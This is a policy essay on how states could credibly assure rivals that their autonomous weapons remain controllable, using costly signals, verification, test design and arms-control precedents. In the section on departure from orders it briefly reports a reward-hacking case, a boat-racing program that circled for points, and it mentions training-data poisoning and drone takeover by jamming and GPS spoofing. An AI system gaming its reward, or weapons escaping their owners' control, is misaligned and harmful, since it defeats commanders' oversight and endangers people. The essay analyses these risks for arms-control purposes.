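# How states could credibly assure rivals that their autonomous weapons remain controllable

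## What rivals fear from autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator doing those tasks. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Armed forces are now giving drones similar functions, and in September 2026 the US defense secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring American military drone operations together (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

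A state that fields autonomous weapons may want its rivals to believe that they are controllable, meaning that they stay within the limits their commanders set, that those commanders can stop them, and that nobody else can command them. Its reasons are largely selfish, since a rival that doubts this may shoot at a drone that has merely strayed, or keep its own forces ready to fire at short notice. The rival may also rush half-tested weapons into service for fear of falling behind. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety.

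### What counts as autonomous

The closest thing to a common definition of autonomous weapons is in the *Rolling text* (2025), which the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had drafted by December 2025. It covers any working combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which 128 states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and decide by consensus. In November 2026 these states extended the talks to 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

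The 128 states agreed on the basic elements of a definition on the night of 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Shortly before, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how to read it, according to a United Nations machine transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as one enemy formation that officers have selected themselves, from a class of targets within which the system makes the selection. On this reading, a drone that can attack only the tank column its officers chose falls outside the definition. A drone that can hunt for any tank in a valley falls inside it, even when its crew has switched the hunting mode off, because the drone still has that capability,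 and a rival across the border cannot see whether the mode is on or off.

People make all the targeting decisions for a remotely piloted weapon. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, watches the aircraft's video from the ground, picks a target and releases the missile over a satellite link. If the link fails, the Reaper can keep flying but cannot attack. Semi-autonomous weapons fall between remotely piloted and autonomous ones, because they engage only targets that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) includes "fire and forget" guided missiles in this class. Many of the small attack drones over Ukraine also belong in it, since the pilot marks a target and software steers the drone through jamming on its final approach.

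Two systems now in service are fully autonomous. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on American and allied warships, can detect an incoming missile, judge it a threat and open fire on its own, while sailors stand by to stop it. The Pentagon counts such "operator-supervised" systems as autonomous because, once activated, they can select and engage targets with no further input, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported. Israel's Harpy operates farther from its owners. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. According to the Congressional Research Service, its maker describes it as fully autonomous, and Israel has sold it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Two of those buyers, China and India, share a disputed border.

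The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that autonomous weapons could operate where an enemy has degraded or cut communications. This makes them attractive to militaries, but commanders would also find it hardest to recall them in those conditions.

### Departure from orders

A rival's first fear is that an autonomous weapon will breach its orders, which take the form of limits. The GGE's draft lists the main limits: the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself.

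An ordinary fault can be enough to make a weapon fire on the wrong target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radar missile. The soldiers at the console had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The soldiers could have refused to fire, but a person with that power is a weak safeguard if they have only the machine's classification to go on.

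An autonomous weapon can depart from its government's intentions without any fault. Suppose a government tells a patrol to defend its territorial claims without starting a war. A human officer can work out what that means when a fishing boat strays into a claimed bay. An autonomous system, as CNAS pointed out in a January 2021 paper, will follow its programming even where the rules no longer make sense, and no commander can foresee every situation when writing them. The paper's claim that AI systems cannot understand broad guidance is out of date, since language models now routinely interpret loose instructions. This weakens the objection, but a rival would still want to know how such a model interprets "don't start a war" in a confrontation unlike anything in its training.

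Machine learning can also lead a weapon to behave in ways its owners did not intend. Developers train a system by rewarding a measurable substitute for what they want, and the system may learn to pursue the substitute instead. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described a program that they had rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It drove the boat in circles through the same cluster of targets, repeatedly catching fire, and scored higher than human players without finishing the race. Nobody had hacked the program, and no component had failed. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, classes such "specification problems" as safety risks, along with brittleness, the tendency of a system that performs well in tests to fail when conditions change. A weapon rewarded in simulation for destroying radars might also learn behavior its developers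 did not want, and its owners might find out only when they used it in the field.

### Takeover

The second fear is that outsiders could interfere with a weapon's controls. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost undamaged American stealth surveillance drone, an RQ-170. According to Iranian accounts, electronic-warfare specialists had jammed its control link and fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public record doesn't establish which account is correct. In 2012 a University of Texas team showed that false signals can misdirect a drone, using counterfeit GPS signals to force a small helicopter drone out of its hover. However, their target relied on unencrypted civilian signals, which are much easier to fake than military ones.

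Besides exploiting radio links, an attacker may corrupt a software update, plant misleading examples in a system's training data, or tamper with a component at a supplier's factory. Puscas treats these attacks separately from safety failures because they are deliberate.

A rival may worry that its opponent's autonomous weapons are poorly defended against cyberattack. Although the rival could benefit from that weakness in wartime, in peacetime a third state or an armed group could take command of a weapon, fire it at the rival and leave the owner to take the blame. The owner can hardly reassure the rival by explaining how it protects its communication links, because the rival is the most likely attacker.

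### Escalation faster than judgement

Autonomous weapons can turn an incident into a war even when they work as intended. For example, two rival navies might patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. One programs its drones to point a targeting radar at anything that comes within five kilometres, and the other programs its drones to fire when a targeting radar locks on to them. Each rule is defensible on its own, but when the drones meet, the second navy's drones will fire within seconds, and the first navy's may fire back before either admiral knows about the encounter.

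So far, human decision-making has slowed retaliation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes but called them off the same evening, most of a day after the shootdown. CNAS lists several other waters and borders where drones have been involved in escalatory incidents, including the East and South China Seas, and expects more autonomy to complicate such encounters. Chinese writers call the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". This could happen even if neither side wants it, because when one state's machines decide faster, even if they decide badly, the other feels pressure to remove people from its own decision-making.

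No known clash between armed forces has unfolded this way, so the evidence comes from war games and analogy. The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacting to one another helped to drive American share prices down by about nine per cent, most of it within minutes. Prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange's safety mechanism halted trading in one key contract for five seconds, but two navies in a strait have no outside body that could pause a clash between them.

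### The malfunction excuse

If autonomous weapons can go wrong, a government can order an attack and call it an accident. Rivals therefore have reason to doubt any government that claims an accident, whether or not it is telling the truth.

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of unintended attacks. To the state being attacked, any of these would look like a deliberate strike. In March 2022 an Indian cruise missile, which was not autonomous, flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Two days later India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own and in August dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures. Nothing suggests that the launch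 was deliberate, but India's explanation had changed from a malfunction to human error, and Pakistan could not check either explanation.

Reliability alone does not remove the fear that a state will order a strike and call it an accident. Suppose a government believes that accidental strikes by its neighbour's weapons are exactly as likely as deliberate strikes that the neighbour would disown. When a strike comes, the odds that it was deliberate are even, and the neighbour's denial doesn't change them, because a neighbour that had ordered the strike would also deny it. Now suppose the neighbour cuts its accident rate to a tenth and convinces the government that it has done so. Everyone benefits from fewer accidents, but when a strike does come, the odds are now ten to one that it was deliberate. Better control therefore makes an attack harder to disown, but it also makes a genuine accident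 harder to explain, unless the state can show afterwards what happened inside the weapon.

### Confidence-building, verification and assurance

Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measure" for an agreed or unilateral step, such as notice, observation or a hotline, meant to reduce mistrust and misreading between states. Verification is narrower and more demanding, because the rival or a third party must check that a state is keeping a commitment. Assurance is the effort to make a rival believe a claim, and it succeeds only if the rival does. Warning a neighbour that armed drones will exercise near the border on Tuesday is a confidence-building measure. If the neighbour's inspectors attend and confirm that the drones stayed inside the announced area, that is verification. Neither step assures the neighbour if its generals conclude that the drones stayed there because inspectors were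 watching.

Engineers use "verification" differently, to mean a developer's own checks that a product meets its specification. A general who announces that a weapon has passed verification may mean only that it passed its developer's checks.

Cold War enemies found ways to reduce danger without trusting each other. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* describes the Soviet-American hotline of 1963, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and the European measures that began in 1975 with voluntary notice and observation of major military activities and included on-site inspections by 1990. Those inspectors could count tanks, but the limits on an autonomous weapon are largely in its software, which inspectors can't check by counting.

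### Why control at home does not reassure a rival

The United States has published unusually detailed rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive, requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and three to approve them before fielding. Developers must test the weapons against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request an operator's input. Designers must also protect weapons against tampering and provide clear procedures for switching functions off.

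A commander who knows that the department enforces all this has good grounds for confidence, but a foreign ministry has much weaker grounds. It can read the directive but not the test results, and the officials who judge the tests answer to the government whose word is in question. Some weapons do not need the special approvals, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases and fire only at equipment. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, even though the drone at the centre of the 2019 crisis was unarmed.

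The department can also change its own rules. In January 2026 the defense secretary ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the order implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Rivals can misunderstand even a public rule. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and world leaders keep citing a nonexistent American requirement for a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each attack. The US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a commander can meet that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A rival reassured by the supposed requirement would therefore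 be counting on human approval of each attack, which the United States never promised.

Letting rivals inspect the weapon would resolve some of these doubts. States resist this partly out of a legitimate concern that a rival who learned from the code how a weapon stays within its limits might also learn how to defeat it. At the September 2026 session, Türkiye stated for the record that the group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

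Before it relaxed its guard, then, a rival's defence ministry would need answers to questions like these:

- Which of the other side's weapons can choose their own targets, and how could we tell when that mode is on?
- What limits have their commanders set, and do the weapons keep to them when the link is down or the surroundings differ from the test range?
- Can a commander recall a weapon after launch, how long does that take, and what does the weapon do if the order never arrives?
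- Who else could gain command of it, and would its owners notice?
- Is the software in the field today the software that passed the tests?
- What will it do if our own forces approach it, jam it or fire at it, and how long will people on both sides have to intervene?
- If it strikes us and they call it an accident, what could they show us that they could not have forged?

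## What makes an assurance believable

A government's announcement that its autonomous weapons are fully under control would persuade almost nobody, because a government whose drones had recently strayed would make the same announcement. Political scientists call such statements "cheap talk". They are easy to make whether or not they are true, so a rival learns nothing from them.

A government that says its autonomous weapons are controllable may be sincere but wrong. Its generals may have reported that the tests went well, and the tests may have missed a situation in which the weapons fail. A rival therefore has to judge both whether the government means what it says and whether it is right about its own weapons. The government can show that it is sincere by making a promise that requires a sacrifice, but the rival also needs evidence about the weapons to know whether the government is right.

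A state's assurances may be more believable when it maintains them for years. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a formal model in which states reassure each other by consistently presenting themselves as cooperative, because a hostile state would find its hostility burdensome to hide. By the same reasoning, a government whose drones often malfunctioned would have to silence crews and explain wreckage, so a long record without reported incidents is some evidence that its drones are controllable. But that record is weak evidence against undiscovered faults, because the government has no need to hide a fault it doesn't know about.

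### Promises that cost something

A costly signal is an act that would be harder or more expensive for a state with bad intentions or poor control than for an honest one. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send one. They can tie their hands, for example with a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front that they cannot recover, such as by mobilising troops. Slantchev points out that military acts often do both. Fitting every drone with a recall receiver, for instance, costs money immediately and makes it harder for the government to claim later that it could not have stopped an attack.

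Sunk costs work less well for reassurance than for threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. It concludes that an aggressive state would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, because it has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm while it arms. The same problem arises with control of autonomous weapons. A government with unreliable drones has a strong reason to keep its rivals calm, since its drones are more likely to start a clash. If it would accept the same sunk costs as a government with reliable drones, rivals cannot use those costs to tell the two apart.

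A country with overwhelming power is an extreme case, because it could stop caring about its reputation. Two states with drones on a disputed border will still be dealing with each other next year, so either one would lose more by breaking a promise.

According to *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), reassurance can work between states that mistrust each other only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Suppose one of two neighbours pulls its armed drones thirty kilometres back from the border and waits three months for the other to follow. A state that wants a quiet border may accept the danger because it greatly values a mutual pullback, but a state planning an attack would be giving up its head start for something it doesn't value. The pullback has to be large enough that a state planning an attack wouldn't make it, and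 small enough that an honest state would survive misjudging its neighbour. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, which a government preparing to invade western Europe would have been unlikely to do.

Theorists disagree about how often such a gesture is available. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, some think states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions. Others think well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to be believed but not so much that it is too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes add that there is little empirical work on how well-meaning states come to trust each other.

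### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI.

The most familiar way to make an assurance believable is tying hands, which means making a public commitment that would be politically damaging to break. CSET's examples include policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI systems. A defence minister could publish a line on a map and promise that no armed drone will cross it without a human order. If a drone crossed without one, the minister would have to explain it in parliament. However, Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained by it. A government can also rewrite a published policy, as the Pentagon's 2026 review of its AI restraints suggests.

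CSET suggests large investments in testing facilities as a sunk cost. A range where engineers can jam and deceive a whole squadron of drones might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The amount spent proves little, for the reason Patell and Guest give. The range itself is better evidence that a state cares about faults, because a state that didn't would have less use for a place to find them. But the same range would also help a state make its drones more lethal.

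Instalment costs fall due over time, whatever the state does later. Kai Quek, the political scientist whose scheme CSET draws on, gives the example of a nuclear base on foreign soil, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. A state could take on an instalment cost by agreeing to retest its drones in front of foreign observers after every major software update. The expense alone would again not distinguish states with good control from those with poor control. But each test could also reveal control failures, and a state with poor control has more of them to reveal.

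A reducible cost is one that a state pays up front and partly recovers if it behaves as promised. CSET's example is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret. A targeting system built that way might perform slightly worse at first, but the state could make up for this later by diagnosing faults faster.

Patell and Guest also discuss placing assets in escrow, to be forfeited if a state breaks its commitment. Suppose a state deposits $500 million with a neutral bank and loses it if any of its drones fires outside an agreed area, whatever the cause, including a malfunction. If the state's control is good and the yearly chance of such an incident is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $5 million a year. If its control is poor and the chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss is $100 million a year, twenty times as much. Patell and Guest admit that such schemes are largely without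 precedent. The two states would also have to agree on who decides where the drone was when it fired.

All four signals can become outdated. A signal may accurately reveal a government's intentions today, but the government or its aims may later change, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. Autonomous weapons can make a signal outdated faster, since a software update can change how an entire fleet behaves overnight.

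### How much a test should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a successful test is worth. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its neighbour's drone force is controlled. The neighbour invites foreign officers to a demonstration, on a range it chose and with drones it chose. A controlled force would pass 95 per cent of the time. An uncontrolled one would pass 80 per cent of the time, because its owner can rehearse and avoid the known weak spots. After a pass, the probability that the force is controlled is:

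(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

So the demonstration has moved the rival from 50 per cent to about 54.

Now suppose the rival picks the drones itself, at random from the units in the field, and sets the conditions on the morning of the test. A controlled force still passes 95 per cent of the time, but an uncontrolled one passes only 20 per cent. If the rival again starts out 50 per cent confident that the force is controlled, a pass raises its confidence to about 83 per cent. This pass is stronger evidence than the one at the demonstration, even though a controlled force is no more likely to pass, because an uncontrolled force would probably have failed.

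Nine successful demonstrations would persuade a rival about as much as one random test, but only if each demonstration were independent of the others. If the test range leaves out the one condition that makes the drones fail, they will pass there every time, and repeating the demonstration will give the rival no more evidence than the first one did.

Agreeing to the random test is itself a credible signal of control, because the test is riskier for a government whose control is poor. A controlled force has a 5 per cent chance of failing, compared with 80 per cent for an uncontrolled force, and a failure would cut the rival's belief that the force is controlled to about 6 per cent. A government that knows its control is poor will therefore find a reason to decline. A government that wrongly believes its control is good will accept, and the test will probably expose the mistake. This is the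 main advantage of a test over a promise, which an overconfident government can make in good faith.

The gain shrinks quickly if the rival suspects cheating. Suppose an uncontrolled force would pass 80 per cent of the time if the owner steered the selection towards its best drones, and the rival thinks there is an even chance that the owner did so. A pass then raises the rival's confidence to only 66 per cent. The rival's initial confidence matters too. If it starts at 10 per cent, a pass in a fair random test raises it to about 35 per cent, and a general staff is unlikely to lower its alert level on those odds.

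Real people may also revise their beliefs less than the formula says they should. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals drove opinions further apart. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament. Both of Fearon's signals affected how resolved a state seemed, but members differed widely in how credible they found the signals. Those differences were more closely related to members' general outlook on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. That experiment concerned threats, and hawks may be even harder to persuade with reassurance.

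### Why openness can be dangerous

A rival can't inspect drones picked at random from the field without getting close to the force that operates them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of exposure is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons, even when a deal would save both sides money. Monitoring has to reveal enough for the rival to catch cheating (their "transparency requirement") but not so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (their "security requirement").

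In their model one state may secretly build a banned weapon. In each period the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the state keeps its word if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is the most the state can gain from the deal, and therefore the most it can lose if the deal collapses. G is the advantage the new weapon would bring over being caught and punished, and k is what the state gives up to make the attempt. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If the attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the rival needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15 per cent, that minimum rises to almost 60 per cent. Quick cheating therefore requires close monitoring, and a software update that removes a limit is among the quickest ways to cheat.

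A state's security needs limit how much monitoring it can accept. A deal is possible only if the level of monitoring that reassures the rival is lower than the level that endangers the monitored state. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, this limit would disappear and the two states could always strike a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the sites of the security office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A state that refuses to let inspectors into its drone units may likewise be hiding something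 other than poor control of its weapons.

An attacker could exploit an autonomous weapon's limits even without seeing its code. If a state proves that its drones break off whenever they detect a red cross, an enemy can stop them by painting red crosses on whatever it wants to protect. If the state proves that its drones never leave a certain valley, the enemy can put its missile launchers in the next one. A state gives away much less by promising limits on peacetime patrols, because those limits would lapse in a war.

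The trade-off between verification and secrecy can also ease. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, until officials in Washington realised that they could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty provided for less intrusive checks, including a sensor at a factory exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This was a precursor to what arms controllers now call an information barrier. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence.

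Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could do the monitoring and report only whether the state was complying, although the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows that this can fail. They also expect better sensors to help, because a rival that can see enough from outside does not need to be let in.

### Weapons that look like something else

Observers outside a country have a hard time seeing enough of its drones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares twenty-four weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how integrated they are. Integration means how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and so how many other secrets an inspector might stumble on. Battleships looked nothing like cargo vessels, so navies could limit them in the 1920s without inspections. Nuclear plants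 can serve either purpose, but they are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states could tolerate inspectors there.

Vaynman and Volpe find that arms control agreements almost always fail in a "dead zone", where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The zone includes cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. The only exception is the treaty banning biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. They expect military AI to fall in the zone too. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, adds that armed forces can cheaply adapt large general-purpose AI models from civilian use, which makes it harder to tell what a state intends by building one.

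Observers of autonomous weapons also have to tell one military drone from another. Ukrainian drones that finish an attack despite jamming may carry a library of permitted targets in their software, as Michael Horowitz explains in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. From a distance, such a drone could look identical to one that abandons its attack when it loses the link to its operator.

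An assurance of control requires less inspection than the agreements to limit weapons that Vaynman and Volpe studied. The owner admits to having the drones and wants the rival to believe that they remain under control, so inspectors don't have to search civilian factories for hidden weapons. The rival still has to worry about drones the owner has not declared. Patell and Guest make the same point about AI systems in general, arguing that proving the known ones safe is not enough if there may be others.

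For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend agreements that limit behaviour instead of capability. A coastguard radar can show that a drone crossed a line, and nobody has to read the drone's code to confirm it. They acknowledge that, under such agreements, the rival learns of a violation only after the damage is done.

### Reasons to keep a rival guessing

Some strategists would object that a state can benefit from its rival's doubts. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A threat to start an all-out war deliberately is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a state can create a risk of war that neither side fully controls, which Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". For example, if one person in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other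 rows, the other will not believe it, but if the first starts rocking the boat, the other may row. Schelling warned that too much safety can weaken such a threat. A small state facing a large navy might therefore be happy for the enemy's admirals to suspect that its drones could fire by themselves.

Yet Schelling's tactic needs more control than it seems to. He imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel that might set off a war on any day and would keep spinning until the enemy met his demands. The enemy gives in because doing so stops the wheel. Drones that are out of control may fire on a ship that is sailing away as readily as on one that is approaching, so the threat gives the enemy no reason to retreat. A state that wants its drones to deter a rival has to convince that rival that they won't fire if it stays away.

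Doubt can also make an attack more likely. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how each side's fear of what the other fears might multiply the danger of a first strike. An admiral who thinks the drones overhead might fire without warning has a reason to shoot them down first, and their owner, who can guess this, has a reason to use them early. Schelling wrote that states generally want to minimize the likelihood of accidental war. Patell and Guest note that at some points in the Cold War the United States, in its own interest, shaped its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

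These replies do not fully answer the objection. A state that expects to lose any conventional fight may still want its rival to be frightened, and will probably refuse to give assurances. Most other states would give up little by offering them, because machines are only one source of chance in a crisis, along with officers who misread a radar and ministers who panic.

The other objection is that well-controlled weapons are easier to use. A president who worries that drones might attack the wrong ship will keep them in port, and proof that they obey orders removes the worry. Suppose a fleet flies 100 patrols a year, each with a 4-in-1,000 chance of an unintended attack, for an expected 0.4 attacks a year. If better control cuts the risk per patrol to 1 in 1,000 and the navy responds by flying 500 patrols a year, the expected number rises to 0.5.

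The president is bolder here because of confidence in the drones, which comes mostly from the navy's own tests, so keeping the test results from the rival would not make the president more cautious. Showing them to the rival could even discourage casual use, because the government could no longer pass off an attack as a malfunction. Sharing the results might still encourage use indirectly, by winning over allies or legislators who had been restraining the drones' use. The assuring state could meet that concern by promising to limit the number or area of its patrols when it shares its proof of control. A rival that mainly fears a deliberate attack would need such a limit anyway, because a state with reliable control of its drones can still order them to attack.

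## Turning "under control" into claims that can be checked

No test could show that a government had broken a promise to keep its drones "under control", because the phrase doesn't specify a result that the drones must achieve. Official policies are often just as vague. Senator Ruben Gallego, in a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), credited the Pentagon's directive with ensuring that weapons are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation", but a rival would want to know what level of robustness counts as suitable. The GGE on LAWS draft likewise calls for deactivation "in a timely manner" without setting a time limit.

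*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the means of control into three kinds: limits on how forces use a weapon, measures that shape its surroundings (such as keeping civilians away), and supervision by people who can intervene. A rival can check some measures that shape the surroundings by itself, for instance by watching whether a navy has cleared fishing boats from a firing area. Limits on use and supervision depend on the weapon, so the state has to specify what the weapon will do.

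### Eight separate claims

For an armed drone on peacetime patrol, "under control" breaks down into at least eight claims. The thresholds here are illustrative.

| Claim | What to measure | Possible threshold | What an enemy would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | How often and how far drones cross a published boundary | At most one flight in 10,000 crosses by more than 500 metres | Where the drones will not follow |
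| Duration | Time from take-off until the drone can no longer fire | Six hours | How long to wait |
| Targets | Share of forbidden objects that the drone attacks in trials | At most one in 1,000 | What to disguise its own forces as |
| Engagements | Attacks after one human authorisation | One | How few decoys would use it up |
| Recall | Time from the order until the drone can no longer fire | Ten seconds, in 999 of 1,000 attempts | That a forged order could disarm the drone |
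| Lost link | Time from the last genuine message until the drone can no longer fire | 30 seconds | How long to jam the link |
| No self-change | Whether the mission limits are the same before and after a flight | No changes | That the drone cannot widen its limits to meet a new tactic |
| Takeover | Whether hired attackers can make a drone obey them | No success in 90 days, with a drone to study | Which attacks the owner has tried, and which it may have missed |

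The recall threshold has a precedent in rocketry. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the equipment that destroys a rocket if it veers off course to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a 95 per cent confidence level. The confidence level matters as much as the reliability, because a recall system that has worked ten times out of ten might still fail one time in five. The regulation also required engineers to look for any single fault that could disable the destruct equipment.

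Faults occur more or less at random, so it makes sense to say how often they happen, but an attacker who finds a method that works will use it every time. A claim about takeover therefore has to describe how skilled the attackers were, what access they had and how long they tried.

A state can reveal less by publishing an upper limit instead of the drone's actual performance. For example, a drone that disarms itself 12 seconds after losing its link meets a published limit of 30 seconds, and an enemy does not learn the true figure. However the limit is worded, the enemy still learns that 30 seconds of jamming is always enough to disarm the drone.

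### What happened when states set numbers

States have defined control in measurable terms before, starting with sea mines. A contact mine explodes when something touches it, so once it drifts away, nobody chooses its target. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 (text published by the U.S. Department of State) banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes had to become harmless once they missed their targets.

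An inspector could check the one-hour rule by timing how long a mine took to become harmless. Other parts of the convention gave governments more discretion, such as the promises to "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time and to convert old mines "as soon as possible". The rules applied only if every state fighting in the war had joined. As a result, according to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, although it has influenced customary law. So there is no wartime record of states keeping or breaking the one-hour rule as a binding treaty obligation. The convention also covers only contact mines, which leaves out modern mines that respond to a ship's magnetism or sound. For the same reason, a claim about "any armed drone" would stay useful longer than one about a particular guidance system.

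The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limits how often safety mechanisms can fail in anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from a distance or lay outside marked areas. No more than 10 per cent of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup can fail at most one time in a hundred, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.

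The annex sets these design standards but prescribes no test for them. States could postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years. The protocol provides for annual reports and consultations but not for inspections. The United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* holds the reports governments have submitted about themselves since 2006, which give a rival little evidence beyond each government's own claims.

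The 1991 Gulf War, five years before the protocol, showed that a published failure rate can be far lower than the rate in the field. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon put the failure rate at 0.01 per cent, and its mine office reported that tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground had left none live. In 2002 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, calculated that this rate implied about 12 duds, but a contractor clearing just one of Kuwait's seven sectors had reported 1,977.

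The U.S. Department of Defense replied that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. The contractor had listed 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, although American forces had fired only 432 of them. That is a serious error, but excluding all mines of that type still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the prediction. The Army's own field manual gave a self-destruct failure rate of two to five per cent, which would mean 2,360 to 5,900 duds. The contractor's total is therefore plausible even if its records were careless.

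A failure rate of two to five per cent would still have met the protocol's 30-day limit. A rival has more reason to believe a modest threshold backed by field data than an impressive one based on proving-ground tests. A state that exaggerates also risks discrediting its other promises.

### One in a million of what?

American nuclear weapons designers discovered in the 1960s that a precise number can still be ambiguous. A typical requirement capped the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from a component failure at one in a million. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recounts how Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, noticed that the requirement did not specify whether the limit applied to each weapon, each year or the whole stockpile. The engineers had meant it to apply to each accident, but if it applied to each weapon, a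 stockpile of 10,000 would carry a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no politician could accept.

Walske's letter of March 1968 defined the acceptable risk per weapon lifetime and per accident. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use, the chance that faulty components set off a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. For 10,000 weapons, that limit means a total risk of one in 100,000. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, the limit is one in a million per accident. Warheads had a looser limit of one in 10,000 for the period between launch and the final arming signal.

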